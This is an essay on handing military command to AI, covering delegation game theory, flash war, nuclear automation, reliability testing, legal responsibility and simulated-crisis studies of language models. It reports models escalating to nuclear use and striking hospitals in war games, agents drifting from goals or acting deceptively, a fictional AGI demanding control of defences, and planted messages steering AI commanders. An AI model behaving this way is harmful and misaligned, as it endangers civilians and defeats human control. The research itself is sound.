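In a report covered by The Washington Times (2026), Scale AI executives Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker say that the American military spends two years writing a war plan, which is often out of date before anyone can use it. In a war with China, they write, the military might not have even two days. This is a good reason to draft plans faster, a service Scale AI sells, but not a reason to remove the person who approves them. If AI cut the drafting to two days, a general who spent half an hour reading the plan would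 add about 1% to that time.

Fast decisions can use up the options that slower ones depend on. If an automated system fires 200 interceptors in ten minutes, the general's plan for day nine may be useless. The general can prevent this by ordering the system to keep a reserve, but then has to guess before the raid how large it should be.

Armies also create some of the time pressure themselves. Lacey mentions reports that, early in the Gaza war, Israel's Lavender system identified people to target so efficiently that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. By Lacey's account, that limit came from the rate at which the software produced targets. An army in that position could allow more time by assigning more reviewers or attacking fewer people.

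Forces also move slowly. A ship sailing from Hawaii to Taiwan at 20 knots takes about nine days, however quickly someone orders it to leave. Lacey would answer that missiles, drones and cyberweapons already in range will fight the first battle, and that the side that loses it may have no fleet left to send. He could be right about that first battle, but he accepts that it might not end the war.

The Iran campaign suggests that fast strikes can achieve less than expected even against a much weaker enemy. Ferguson points out that AI helped American forces hit many targets quickly, but didn't seem to give them a good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Iran did this mostly with threats, a few drone strikes and some mines. The fast targeting also ran down American stocks of some weapons that will take many months to replace.

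Armies might also refuse to reorganise. Scharre told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that cavalry officers were not keen on tanks, and that American officers today strongly believe humans should stay in the loop. He thinks caution is natural because militaries don't know what works until they fight. He also thinks the advantage usually goes to whoever finds the best way to use a technology, not necessarily to whoever has it first. A state that rushed to delegate might therefore gain much less than the game's 4.

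This resistance delays the change but may collapse in a war. According to Scharre, armies took three and a half years to adapt their tactics to the firepower of the First World War, and Britain lost 19,000 men on the first day of the Somme. A government that saw its officers losing to machines would probably overrule those officers more quickly than armies adapted then.

The strongest objection in practice is that unreliable weapons hurt their owner. An army has reason to object to a system that shoots down its own aircraft, even without a treaty or any sympathy for the enemy's civilians. After Kendall's speech in 2016, three Army leaders publicly disagreed with him. General David Perkins said that an artillery shell is already autonomous once it leaves the barrel, which is why the Army checks so much before firing it. He wanted the same process for weapons with ten times as much autonomy.

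In the game, this objection means that *c* is high, and if it is above 2, both states keep their officers even if they don't trust each other. But suppose a state is about to lose, and keeping its officers would mean being conquered, which it values at −2 instead of 0. It would then delegate even if *c* were 2.5, because a payoff of −0.5 is better than −2. States are therefore most likely to hand decisions over to unreliable AI when they are desperate, which is also when they have the least time to test it.

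### Flash war

The game leaves out what might happen when two automated forces react to each other. Scharre calls the danger a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales faster than people could follow. Stock markets now have circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply. Scharre sees no good equivalent in war, where nobody can make both sides pause.

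Suppose a faulty sensor near the port causes one side to fire a single missile, and each side's system answers every attack with a strike 50% larger. The tenth reply contains about 58 missiles. The governments have ten hours to call each other before then if officers take an hour over each reply, but less than two minutes if machines take ten seconds.

The rule that sets the size of each reply matters as much as the speed. If each system answered with a strike 20% smaller than the last, the exchange would die out however fast it ran. But a military may want to reply with more force to deter the next attack, or may do so by accident if its sensors count decoys as missiles. Neither side knows the other's rule, and an exchange at machine speed leaves no time for either to correct its own.

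One state can build in a partial circuit breaker by itself. In 2017, Work described such a limit. The military would give a weapon a list of, say, five targets in order of priority, and if it couldn't find one, it would dive into the ocean or destroy itself because it wasn't authorized to pick a substitute. A general could also cap each reply at 20 missiles unless an officer approved more. In the example, that would bring a person back into the decision at the eighth reply. An enemy who knew about the cap could exploit the pause.

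Physical limits would also slow a flash war, because missiles take minutes to arrive and launchers run out of them. The danger is probably greatest in cyberspace and among drones already close to each other. The Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui has written of a battlefield "singularity", after which humans can't keep up and must hand most decisions to machines. Scharre took the idea seriously but thought it unlikely in the near or medium term, because going from small swarms to swarms across a whole front is a big step. AI has since improved very quickly, but no army has taken that step.

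Scharre is more worried about crises before a war. People can follow a vague order such as "defend yourself, but don't start a war", but he isn't sure AI would understand the consequences the same way. Today's language models can explain what such an order means, but developers have to measure how often they would follow it correctly under attack.

*Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University, includes a fictional crisis of this kind. An American AGI tells the country's leaders that it needs control of all defence systems because only it can stop China's AGI. They hand over control on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours, the Chinese AGI puts the threat at nearly 100% and attacks. A state that delegates control so that it is ready if it is attacked can look as though it is about to attack. The story illustrates this problem but, as fiction, is not evidence of it.

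The risk of a flash war would also change the game. Suppose *c* is only 0.5, but when both states delegate, the risk of runaway escalation lowers each state's payoff by another 2. A state that delegates alone gets 3.5 and its rival gets 0, but if both delegate, each gets −0.5. Each state now wants to delegate only if the other does not. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel. A state could try something similar by delegating first, publicly and in a way it can't easily reverse.

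### Who would launch nuclear weapons?

Nuclear threats can also be hard to believe, because a country that carried one out against another nuclear power would usually be destroyed in return. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that automation could make such threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. When Russia had automated the threat, people found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

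Answers to an imagined crisis may not predict what a cabinet would do in a real one. Russia would also have to convince NATO that it had really automated the decision, and that no general could quietly switch the system off. But the experiment does show why the danger of automating the decision might tempt a leader to do it.

The Soviet Union built a defensive system close to this, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, which watched for a nuclear attack. If the system couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to the lower-level official operating it. A person still made the final decision, although nobody would normally trust that person with it. The system guaranteed retaliation even if an American strike had killed the leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs one too.

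The usual argument against automation cites the case of Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Petrov knew that the system was new, and he thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He put the odds that the attack was real at about 50/50 and reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have discounted its own sensor readings. A modern language model might well flag a five-missile attack as implausible, but it could also fail to, and nobody should want to find that out during a real alert.

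Scharre also argues for some use of AI in nuclear operations. States want their weapons to work whenever a leader orders a launch and never otherwise, and AI could help with both. Leaders may have only minutes to respond to a warning, so software that confirmed or dismissed it sooner would give them more time to think. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that the United States is now modernising its nuclear command systems.

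Governments have said that people will keep control of the nuclear launch itself. The United States had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons when China publicly agreed to it in November 2024. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the agreement a valuable first step. They also say that nuclear AI is not currently a priority for the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence and office work.

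These are only political statements. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an AI that decides on its own to launch, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that international consensus on human control is growing, but that there are no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. He adds that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions about how each would put the principle into practice.

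States also have few working arms control agreements or forums to which they could add a commitment on AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. Perry World House is still fairly hopeful about an agreement on AI, because militaries adopt the technology slowly enough that one made now would remain useful for years.

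The game suggests why states made the statements so readily. Most nuclear states would keep people in charge anyway because an accident with an automated launch would do so much harm, so the promise requires no change from them. A binding commitment would matter more for a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike or wants to frighten its neighbours, but these states also have the most reason to refuse one.

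The promise also covers only the last step, so AI could still shape the warning and the options a president sees. And in an automated conventional battle, weapons could hit an enemy's nuclear forces or warning radars before any leader had considered a nuclear launch.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) therefore calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball suggests a formal, ideally binding, commitment by the major nuclear states, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to stop planning for prompt nuclear retaliation. States would find this proposal the hardest to accept, because a state that waits must trust its missiles and leaders to survive a first strike. But it would give leaders hours instead of minutes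 to decide, which would remove much of the reason to automate.

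## How reliable would AI command be?

A state gains from delegating decisions to AI only if the AI rarely makes serious mistakes, and nobody has measured how often it would make them when commanding a war. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, 97% of the best tool's plans were workable, but the tasks were short and had no adaptive enemy. Other researchers had language models run imaginary countries and found that small changes to the set-up could greatly alter the results.

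### How AI command could fail

Some mistakes do much more harm than others, and some are much harder to catch. At the port, they might look like this:

| Kind of failure | Example at the port | Why officers might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The AI reports 40 interceptors in a store that holds 14 | It reads as fluently as a true statement |
| Unfamiliar situation | The enemy attacks with underwater drones for the first time | The AI did well in every earlier raid |
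| Deception | A planted message leads the AI to move a battery | The message looks like ordinary intelligence |
| Shared error | Every port using the same model leaves the same gap | Other headquarters' systems agree with the plan |
| Escalation | The AI answers each raid with a larger strike | Each reply looks reasonable by itself |
| Wrong aim | The AI lets the ammunition stores burn to save interceptors | It looks like sensible prioritising |

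False statements are the most familiar problem. Kane and Chaudhry cite an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27–85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. Those models are old, and a military AI could look up facts such as the number of interceptors instead of relying on memory.

But the AI may also have written the record it looks up. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that maintains a naval task group's map across changes of watch. It passes on sensor detections and its own earlier inferences without marking which is which. The next officer could mistake the system's guess about a submarine for a sighting.

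AI command could give an enemy new ways to deceive. Language models read instructions and information through the same channel, so a sentence that the enemy plants in an intercepted document can work like an order. Connecting several models can also create new weaknesses. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues describe, two models each complied with fewer than 3% of malicious requests when used alone, but an attacker who combined them got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. Human commanders can be deceived too. Before D-Day, double agents and dummy tanks helped persuade German commanders to expect the main landing near Calais.

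Richard and colleagues warn that the risk of one shared model misleading every headquarters at once is also hard to test for, because tests of a single system can't reveal it. An army could buy from several suppliers, but models trained on much the same text may still share some mistakes.

An AI might also pursue a different aim from the one its commander set. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents drifted from their goals during long tasks, and others in which many leading models broke rules or acted deceptively under pressure to get results. Newer models weren't reliably safer. Developers' own checks are imperfect. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their testing programmes in July 2026, and Anthropic's report covered three real-world incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

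None of those cases involved commanding forces, but a wrong aim would be hard to spot in a headquarters. If the AI moved a battery from the ammunition stores to the fuel pier, the order would look the same whether the AI was responding correctly to new intelligence or had misunderstood the general.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied escalation more than any other failure. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, as the leaders of eight imaginary countries. The countries could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks, invade each other or use nuclear weapons, and another model simulated the consequences.

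All five models in the original study escalated early on, sometimes suddenly, although they chose peaceful actions more often than aggressive ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that most also showed rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation, and that a 2025 follow-up found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. Today's models are far more capable, so the original study now matters mainly for its method, which other researchers have used.

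Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate test in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The two didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

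| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so 7% means one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so by the fourth turn of its game.

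The models also never made a concession, even when they were losing, although eight of the 30 actions they could choose were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. This is worrying for command because military orders usually have deadlines. A general who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have thought it too timid. However, Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

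The games probably encouraged aggression, because every game had a winner and no real people would die. Payne says that such simulations need to be calibrated against human reasoning, but he had no human players in the same games.

Benjamin Jensen, who wants AI to shrink military staffs, has since worked with Scale AI on a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and asking every question five times. The models gave about 380,000 answers.

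About half the scenarios were crises in which the model could choose no escalation, conventional force or nuclear force. In these crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threats to use them appeared in 8–22% of answers, depending on the model.

The models also contradicted themselves. When asked each crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time to only 43% of the questions on average. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A general expects an officer to give much the same advice when asked the same question a few minutes apart. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

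Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, which the model had presumably been doing anyway, the launch rate for the English prompt rose to 93%.

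GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these newer studies. It used nuclear weapons in under 2% of its crisis answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, reached tactical nuclear use in nine of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, and launched at least 93% of the time in every condition Touchent tested. Touchent's prompt described a board game, told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and guaranteed victory if it launched. The set-up clearly affects the result at least as much as the choice of model. Ricci (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Age of LLM*, a study of a strategy game in which a rush for nuclear weapons dominated. Usually only one side launched, which Ricci attributes largely to the rules.

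These studies therefore don't establish how often an AI general would start a nuclear war. They do show that a good record in one set-up is weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. This is a serious problem for an army that wants to rely on AI in a crisis nobody has seen before. The newest models tested include Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and there seems to be no public crisis study of GPT-6 or Gemini 4 yet.

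### Would AI attack civilians?

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera and colleagues' method to the laws of war. Those laws forbid attacks on civilian targets but sometimes allow attacks on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, if the military advantage justifies the expected harm to civilians.

In each simulation, one model controlled six imaginary countries for 14 turns, with three actions per country each turn. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets included a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each model.

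| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.8 |

With up to 252 actions in a run, even LLaMA-3.1 chose civilian targets only about 1.4% of the time. But the strikes were clustered. All 27 of Gemini-2.5's civilian strikes occurred in five of its 30 runs, whereas strikes distributed at random would have appeared in about 18. Perhaps one country's attack on a hospital led others to reply in kind. The average number of civilian deaths expected per strike on a dual-use or civilian target also rose during the fighting, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

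Drinkall acknowledges that offering the models so many strikes may have made them more violent. There were also no human players to compare them with. All three models are well behind today's, which might do much better, but only rerunning the benchmark would show this. The differences between the models are still useful evidence that an army's choice of supplier affects how much risk it imposes on civilians.

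### What 99% reliability means

Even an AI that is right 99% of the time will make an average of ten errors if it makes 1,000 independent decisions during a campaign. The chance that it makes no errors is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%.

| Reliability per decision | Average errors in 1,000 decisions | Chance of no errors | Trials without failure needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | About 300 |
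| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | About 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 0.01 | 99% | About 300,000 |

The last column assumes that testers want 95% confidence. An AI that failed once in 10,000 decisions on average would have a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without failing. Testers who see no failures in that many trials can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 10,000. If they saw one failure, they would need about 47,000 trials.

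How reliable an AI needs to be depends on the decision. A general could accept an AI that sends one fuel truck in a hundred to the wrong gate, but the same error rate in choosing targets would have meant about 130 wrong targets among the 13,000 that American forces struck in Iran. Even an error rate of 0.01% would probably have meant one or two.

The arithmetic changes when errors are not independent, as in Drinkall's simulations. Clustered errors leave more campaigns free of mistakes, but the rest go much worse. Clustering also makes testing less informative. Testers who run the same 100 scenarios 300 times each get 30,000 results, but may learn little about a scenario they haven't tested.

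Armies have few chances to test an AI's command decisions in war. An air-defence system can track thousands of aircraft in a month of peacetime, and a logistics agent can plan thousands of deliveries, so armies could collect good evidence of how reliable both are. But a general decides where to fight the next battle perhaps a few dozen times in a war, and most generals never fight a major war. Nobody learns how the alternatives would have turned out, and last year's successes are weaker evidence once the enemy has changed its methods.

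Testers can run any number of trials in simulation, but these only show how the model performs in the simulated war. The model may also soon be replaced. The Pentagon wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so testers would need to run 1,000 trials a day to reach 30,000 before each deadline. They could easily do that in software, but not in exercises with real crews, ships and aircraft.

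### What testers could show instead

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched Agent Network in June 2026. Richard and colleagues examined what such a promise could mean by collecting 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewing a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind those practices, for example that a system will keep the same goal and behave the same way next month, and AI agents weaken all eight.

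Testers usually sort situations into classes and try one or two from each. In one of the paper's imagined cases, an AI moves a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also moves the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester could put both moves in the class "unit reassigned", try only the harmless maintenance move and approve the system.

An agent with a memory can also start to behave differently after it passes its tests, even if nobody has updated its software. By the fourth week at the port, its decisions reflect three weeks of raids that the testers never saw. Erasing the memory would make the test results valid again, but it would also make the agent much less useful.

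Richard and colleagues think testers can't currently support a broad claim such as "this AI can command a brigade". They propose ten narrower claims instead, one of which is that an agent is reliable in a particular role under stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the weather, roads and speeds that a car can handle. An army could certify an AI to schedule the port's fuel deliveries in peacetime, then test it separately for use during raids. Staying within such limits is harder in war than on a road, because the enemy will try to create conditions outside them.

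Another claim is that software blocks certain actions before the AI can carry them out. A program can enforce a rule that nothing may fire into the ferry lane, but an order to "keep the port open without widening the war" is too imprecise to enforce this way.

They also want testers to judge the steps an agent takes as well as its answer. An AI may recommend the right channel for a tanker after reading an out-of-date chart, and the same method could run the next tanker aground. Testers should run each scenario many times to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies, so that they can tell a real change from chance.

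An army could keep an unchanged copy of the agent it tested and regularly compare it with the agent in service on the same problems. If their answers differed too much, the agent in service would lose its approval until testers had examined it again. Test results would expire after a set time, and a named person or office would be responsible for any remaining risk.

This would be much better than testing a system once and deploying it indefinitely. But Richard and colleagues reasoned mostly from documents and did not test any military agents, and many of the methods they recommend are new and untried in command. Secret programmes may already do better. The proposals would also slow deployment, which would be hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's 30-day target. Even some suppliers want more caution. Anthropic has said that its models are not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

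### Does human checking solve the problem?

If an officer caught nine of every ten errors made by a 99% reliable AI, the two together would be 99.9% reliable. Armies rely heavily on the idea that people will catch machines' errors, but people often check machines badly.

In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot led 26 people to a room, and then smoke filled the corridor. All 26 followed the robot's directions instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half had just seen it navigate badly. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined the results of many experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance but made people worse at recovering when the automation failed.

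Training may help people judge how far to trust an AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much, while those with the most knowledge were better calibrated. Asking the AI to explain its advice is less dependable. Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance by making wrong answers sound more plausible.

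Better AI can also make human checking worse. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and a wary officer catches 80% of them, so ten get through. Engineers then cut the errors to ten. The officer now sees so few that she stops looking carefully and catches only 10%, so nine get through. Almost as many errors get through as before, even though the AI makes one-fifth as many.

The best-known wartime example is Israel's Lavender system, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to armed groups. In an investigation published by the Israeli magazine +972 in April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told Yuval Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did so even though an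 internal check had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for comparing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the military hasn't published its records.

If the officers' figures are right, the system misidentified about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking a target's sex would catch only the errors in which Lavender had the sex wrong. A large military could have spent half an hour reviewing each person on the list. That would have taken 18,500 hours, or less than three weeks for 100 analysts working ten-hour days.

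More time helps only if the officer, like a checking program, has information the AI lacks. At the port, the officer would catch the false report of 40 interceptors faster by phoning the storekeeper than by studying the AI's reasoning for an hour.

### Human commanders also make mistakes

Human commanders are unreliable too, which weakens this argument against AI. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Even an AI that only read out the altitude might have prevented the attack.

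Long deliberation doesn't always help people either. In August 2021, American forces followed a car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook water containers for explosives, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

These cases don't show how often commanders err, because nobody keeps a list of all the decisions that went well. Most simulated crises have had no human players. One exception, which Payne describes, is a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that simulated a crisis between the United States and China. Language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those models were much older than today's.

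In a fair comparison, officers and the AI would get the same cases, information and time, and a team playing the enemy would try to fool both. Graders shouldn't know which decisions came from a machine. They should also weigh mistakes by the harm done, because a system that makes half as many errors is no improvement if its errors sink ferries while the officers' errors only delay trucks. The test should include officers working with AI, since few armies would choose to use AI alone at first.

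If officers make a serious mistake in 5% of cases and the AI in 2%, about 600 cases for each would usually be enough for such a test to show the difference. Fifty officers could do 12 cases each. Comparing rare disasters would take far more cases, roughly 11,000 for each if officers cause a disaster in one of every 1,000 decisions and the AI in one of every 10,000.

Average error rates also leave out the danger of shared mistakes. Imagine the enemy tries the same trick on 20 ports at once. Each human commander has a 5% chance of falling for it, independently of the others. The AI has only a 2% chance, but all 20 ports run the same model and react identically, so if one is fooled, they all are.

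| | Ports lost on average | Chance of losing at least ten |
|---|---|---|
| Human commanders | 1 | About one in 90 million |
| One AI model | 0.4 | One in 50 |

The AI is better on average than human officers but much more likely to lose the war within hours. In practice, the difference in risk would be smaller because officers who attended the same staff college share some blind spots, and copies of a model that see different local information won't always make the same choice. An army could reduce the risk further by using different models at different ports or leaving some ports under human command.

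Armies could run this kind of comparison now for air defence, supply and target checking, where cases are plentiful and graders can often establish the right answer. If AI did better there, keeping a slower and less accurate officer in charge would lead to more deaths, possibly including civilian ones. For generals' decisions about whole campaigns, the evidence would have to come mostly from war games, so armies could be no more confident in an AI general than in the games.

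## Who answers for what an AI commander does?

Even an AI that makes fewer mistakes than human officers will sometimes destroy a school or a clinic. An army can court-martial an officer who does this, and an international court can try the officer for a war crime. No court can punish a planning system, so prosecutors would have to find a guilty person among those who built, approved or used it.

### Crimes a commander never ordered

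The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under Article 25, anyone who orders a war crime is guilty of it. Article 28, on command responsibility, also makes commanders guilty of some crimes that they never ordered. Prosecutors have to prove that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime;
2. the commander knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known;
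3. the commander didn't take every reasonable step available to prevent the crime, stop it or report it; and
4. the crime resulted from this failure to control the forces properly.

This principle predates the ICC. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for atrocities by his troops in the Philippines, without proof that he had ordered them. Modern judges require more than that to convict a commander. Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, was the first person the ICC convicted under Article 28. Appeal judges overturned the conviction in 2018, partly because the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it is to control troops in another country.

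The "should have known" test for military commanders is easier to meet than the intent and knowledge that most of the Statute's crimes require. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. If AI replaced a general, the nearest human superior might be a minister, who would be harder to convict. A court could still apply the commander's test to a minister who personally ran the war.

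The United States, Russia, China and Israel don't belong to the International Criminal Court (ICC), so it would mostly be up to them to prosecute their own generals, which states rarely do.

### A clinic near the port

Suppose the general defending the port lets an AI strike enemy launch sites within limits she has set. One night the AI mistakes a clinic for a drone depot and orders an automated battery to destroy it. The strike kills 40 people. Any local map would have shown that the building was a clinic.

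Prosecutors would probably start with the general. She didn't order an attack on a clinic, so they would turn to Article 28. They might fail to meet its first condition, that her "forces" committed a crime, because no court has found that software can have criminal intent. If a lieutenant had been shelling clinics on purpose, a court could convict the general for failing to notice. Because an AI did it, prosecutors may have to prove that she herself meant the attack or was practically certain it would happen.

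They could argue that leaving the AI switched on was her own criminal act. Their chances would then depend on what she knew.

| What the general knew | Criminal case against her |
|---|---|
| She had told the AI to treat clinics as targets | Very strong, because she ordered the crime |
| The AI had hit two clinics that week, and she changed nothing | Fairly strong, because she could see what was likely to happen next |
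| A test report said the AI misidentifies one building in 100 | Weak, although she may have neglected her duty to take precautions |
| The AI had passed every test and had never hit a clinic | Very weak |

The third case would probably be the most common. If she fires all 300 of her missiles at that error rate, she can expect about three to hit the wrong building, but she can't know which three. Generals accept similar odds with human pilots, and courts don't treat that as knowledge of a crime. But the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. She would be at fault if she had skipped an easy check, such as comparing each building with a civilian map, though not every breach of that duty is a war crime.

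An officer on watch might have been able to stop the missile. He faces serious consequences if he saw the word "clinic" on his screen and did nothing. But if he had 20 seconds and the same incorrect database as the AI, he had no more information than it did.

The developer is harder to hold responsible. The ICC can convict someone of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and a company that sells faulty software has no such purpose. Suing the company may not work either. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, some of the victims' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis system. An American appeals court dismissed both claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

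The official who approved the AI would be at most risk of punishment if they had signed despite test results that showed the fault. Even then, a reprimand is more likely than a trial, because the approval may have come years earlier and covered thousands of uses.

The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes it responsible for everything its armed forces do and liable for compensation if they break the rules. Nobody has to identify a guilty individual, and it makes little difference whether a lieutenant or a program chose the target. But somebody has to make the state pay. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families of the *Vincennes* victims $61.8 million without admitting liability, with $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim.

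### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper than the wording of treaties. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), with an argument about machines that learn:

1. People are fairly responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use will do things that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
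3. So nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies must give them up. He thought a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and that no one fairly can be when the machine makes the decision. The programmer may have warned the army about the machine's limits, the commander can't control what it chooses, and the machine can't suffer punishment. Sparrow compared such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to fully control them but don't understand enough to deserve the blame.

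The second premise fits AI agents with memory, since their behavior can change after testers have approved them. The first is more doubtful. Someone who releases a tiger in a market is responsible for the people it bites, even though nobody could have predicted which ones. Marcus Schulzke made a similar reply to Sparrow in 2013, arguing that the officers and civilian leaders who decide where and how a machine may fight share responsibility for the results.

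The tiger's owner obviously did something wrong, though. A general whose AI had passed demanding tests and killed fewer civilians than her officers would have did what a careful commander should, so punishing her for the clinic would be punishing her for bad luck. But nobody would deserve punishment if a careful human pilot had made the same honest mistake, so AI doesn't create a new gap in responsibility in cases like this.

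There could be a new gap in responsibility if the AI bombed the clinic on purpose. Suppose it correctly identified the building, worked out that fewer doctors would mean fewer enemy soldiers returning to the front, and fired. A human who did this would be a war criminal. But if the general had forbidden attacks on clinics and had good evidence that the AI obeyed such rules, no one could be convicted of the atrocity, even though it was deliberate. Sparrow's argument is strongest in this case. Drinkall's simulations, in which models sometimes selected civilian targets to strike, suggest that this is plausible, though with better tests fewer generals could reasonably believe that such an AI would obey the rules.

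Hellström predicted in 2012 that people would increasingly blame the weapon itself, because they want something to blame and the machine is convenient, according to MINT Research's literature review *AI in War and by the Military*. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, expected blame to fall on the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, except that the person absorbs blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on operators and pilots whom the automation had confused.

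The two predictions are compatible, since a general might blame the AI while the company that made it blames the officer on watch. One question in the review is why any institution would voluntarily close a responsibility gap that benefits it. A defence ministry, for example, gains little from keeping records that could be used to convict its own generals.

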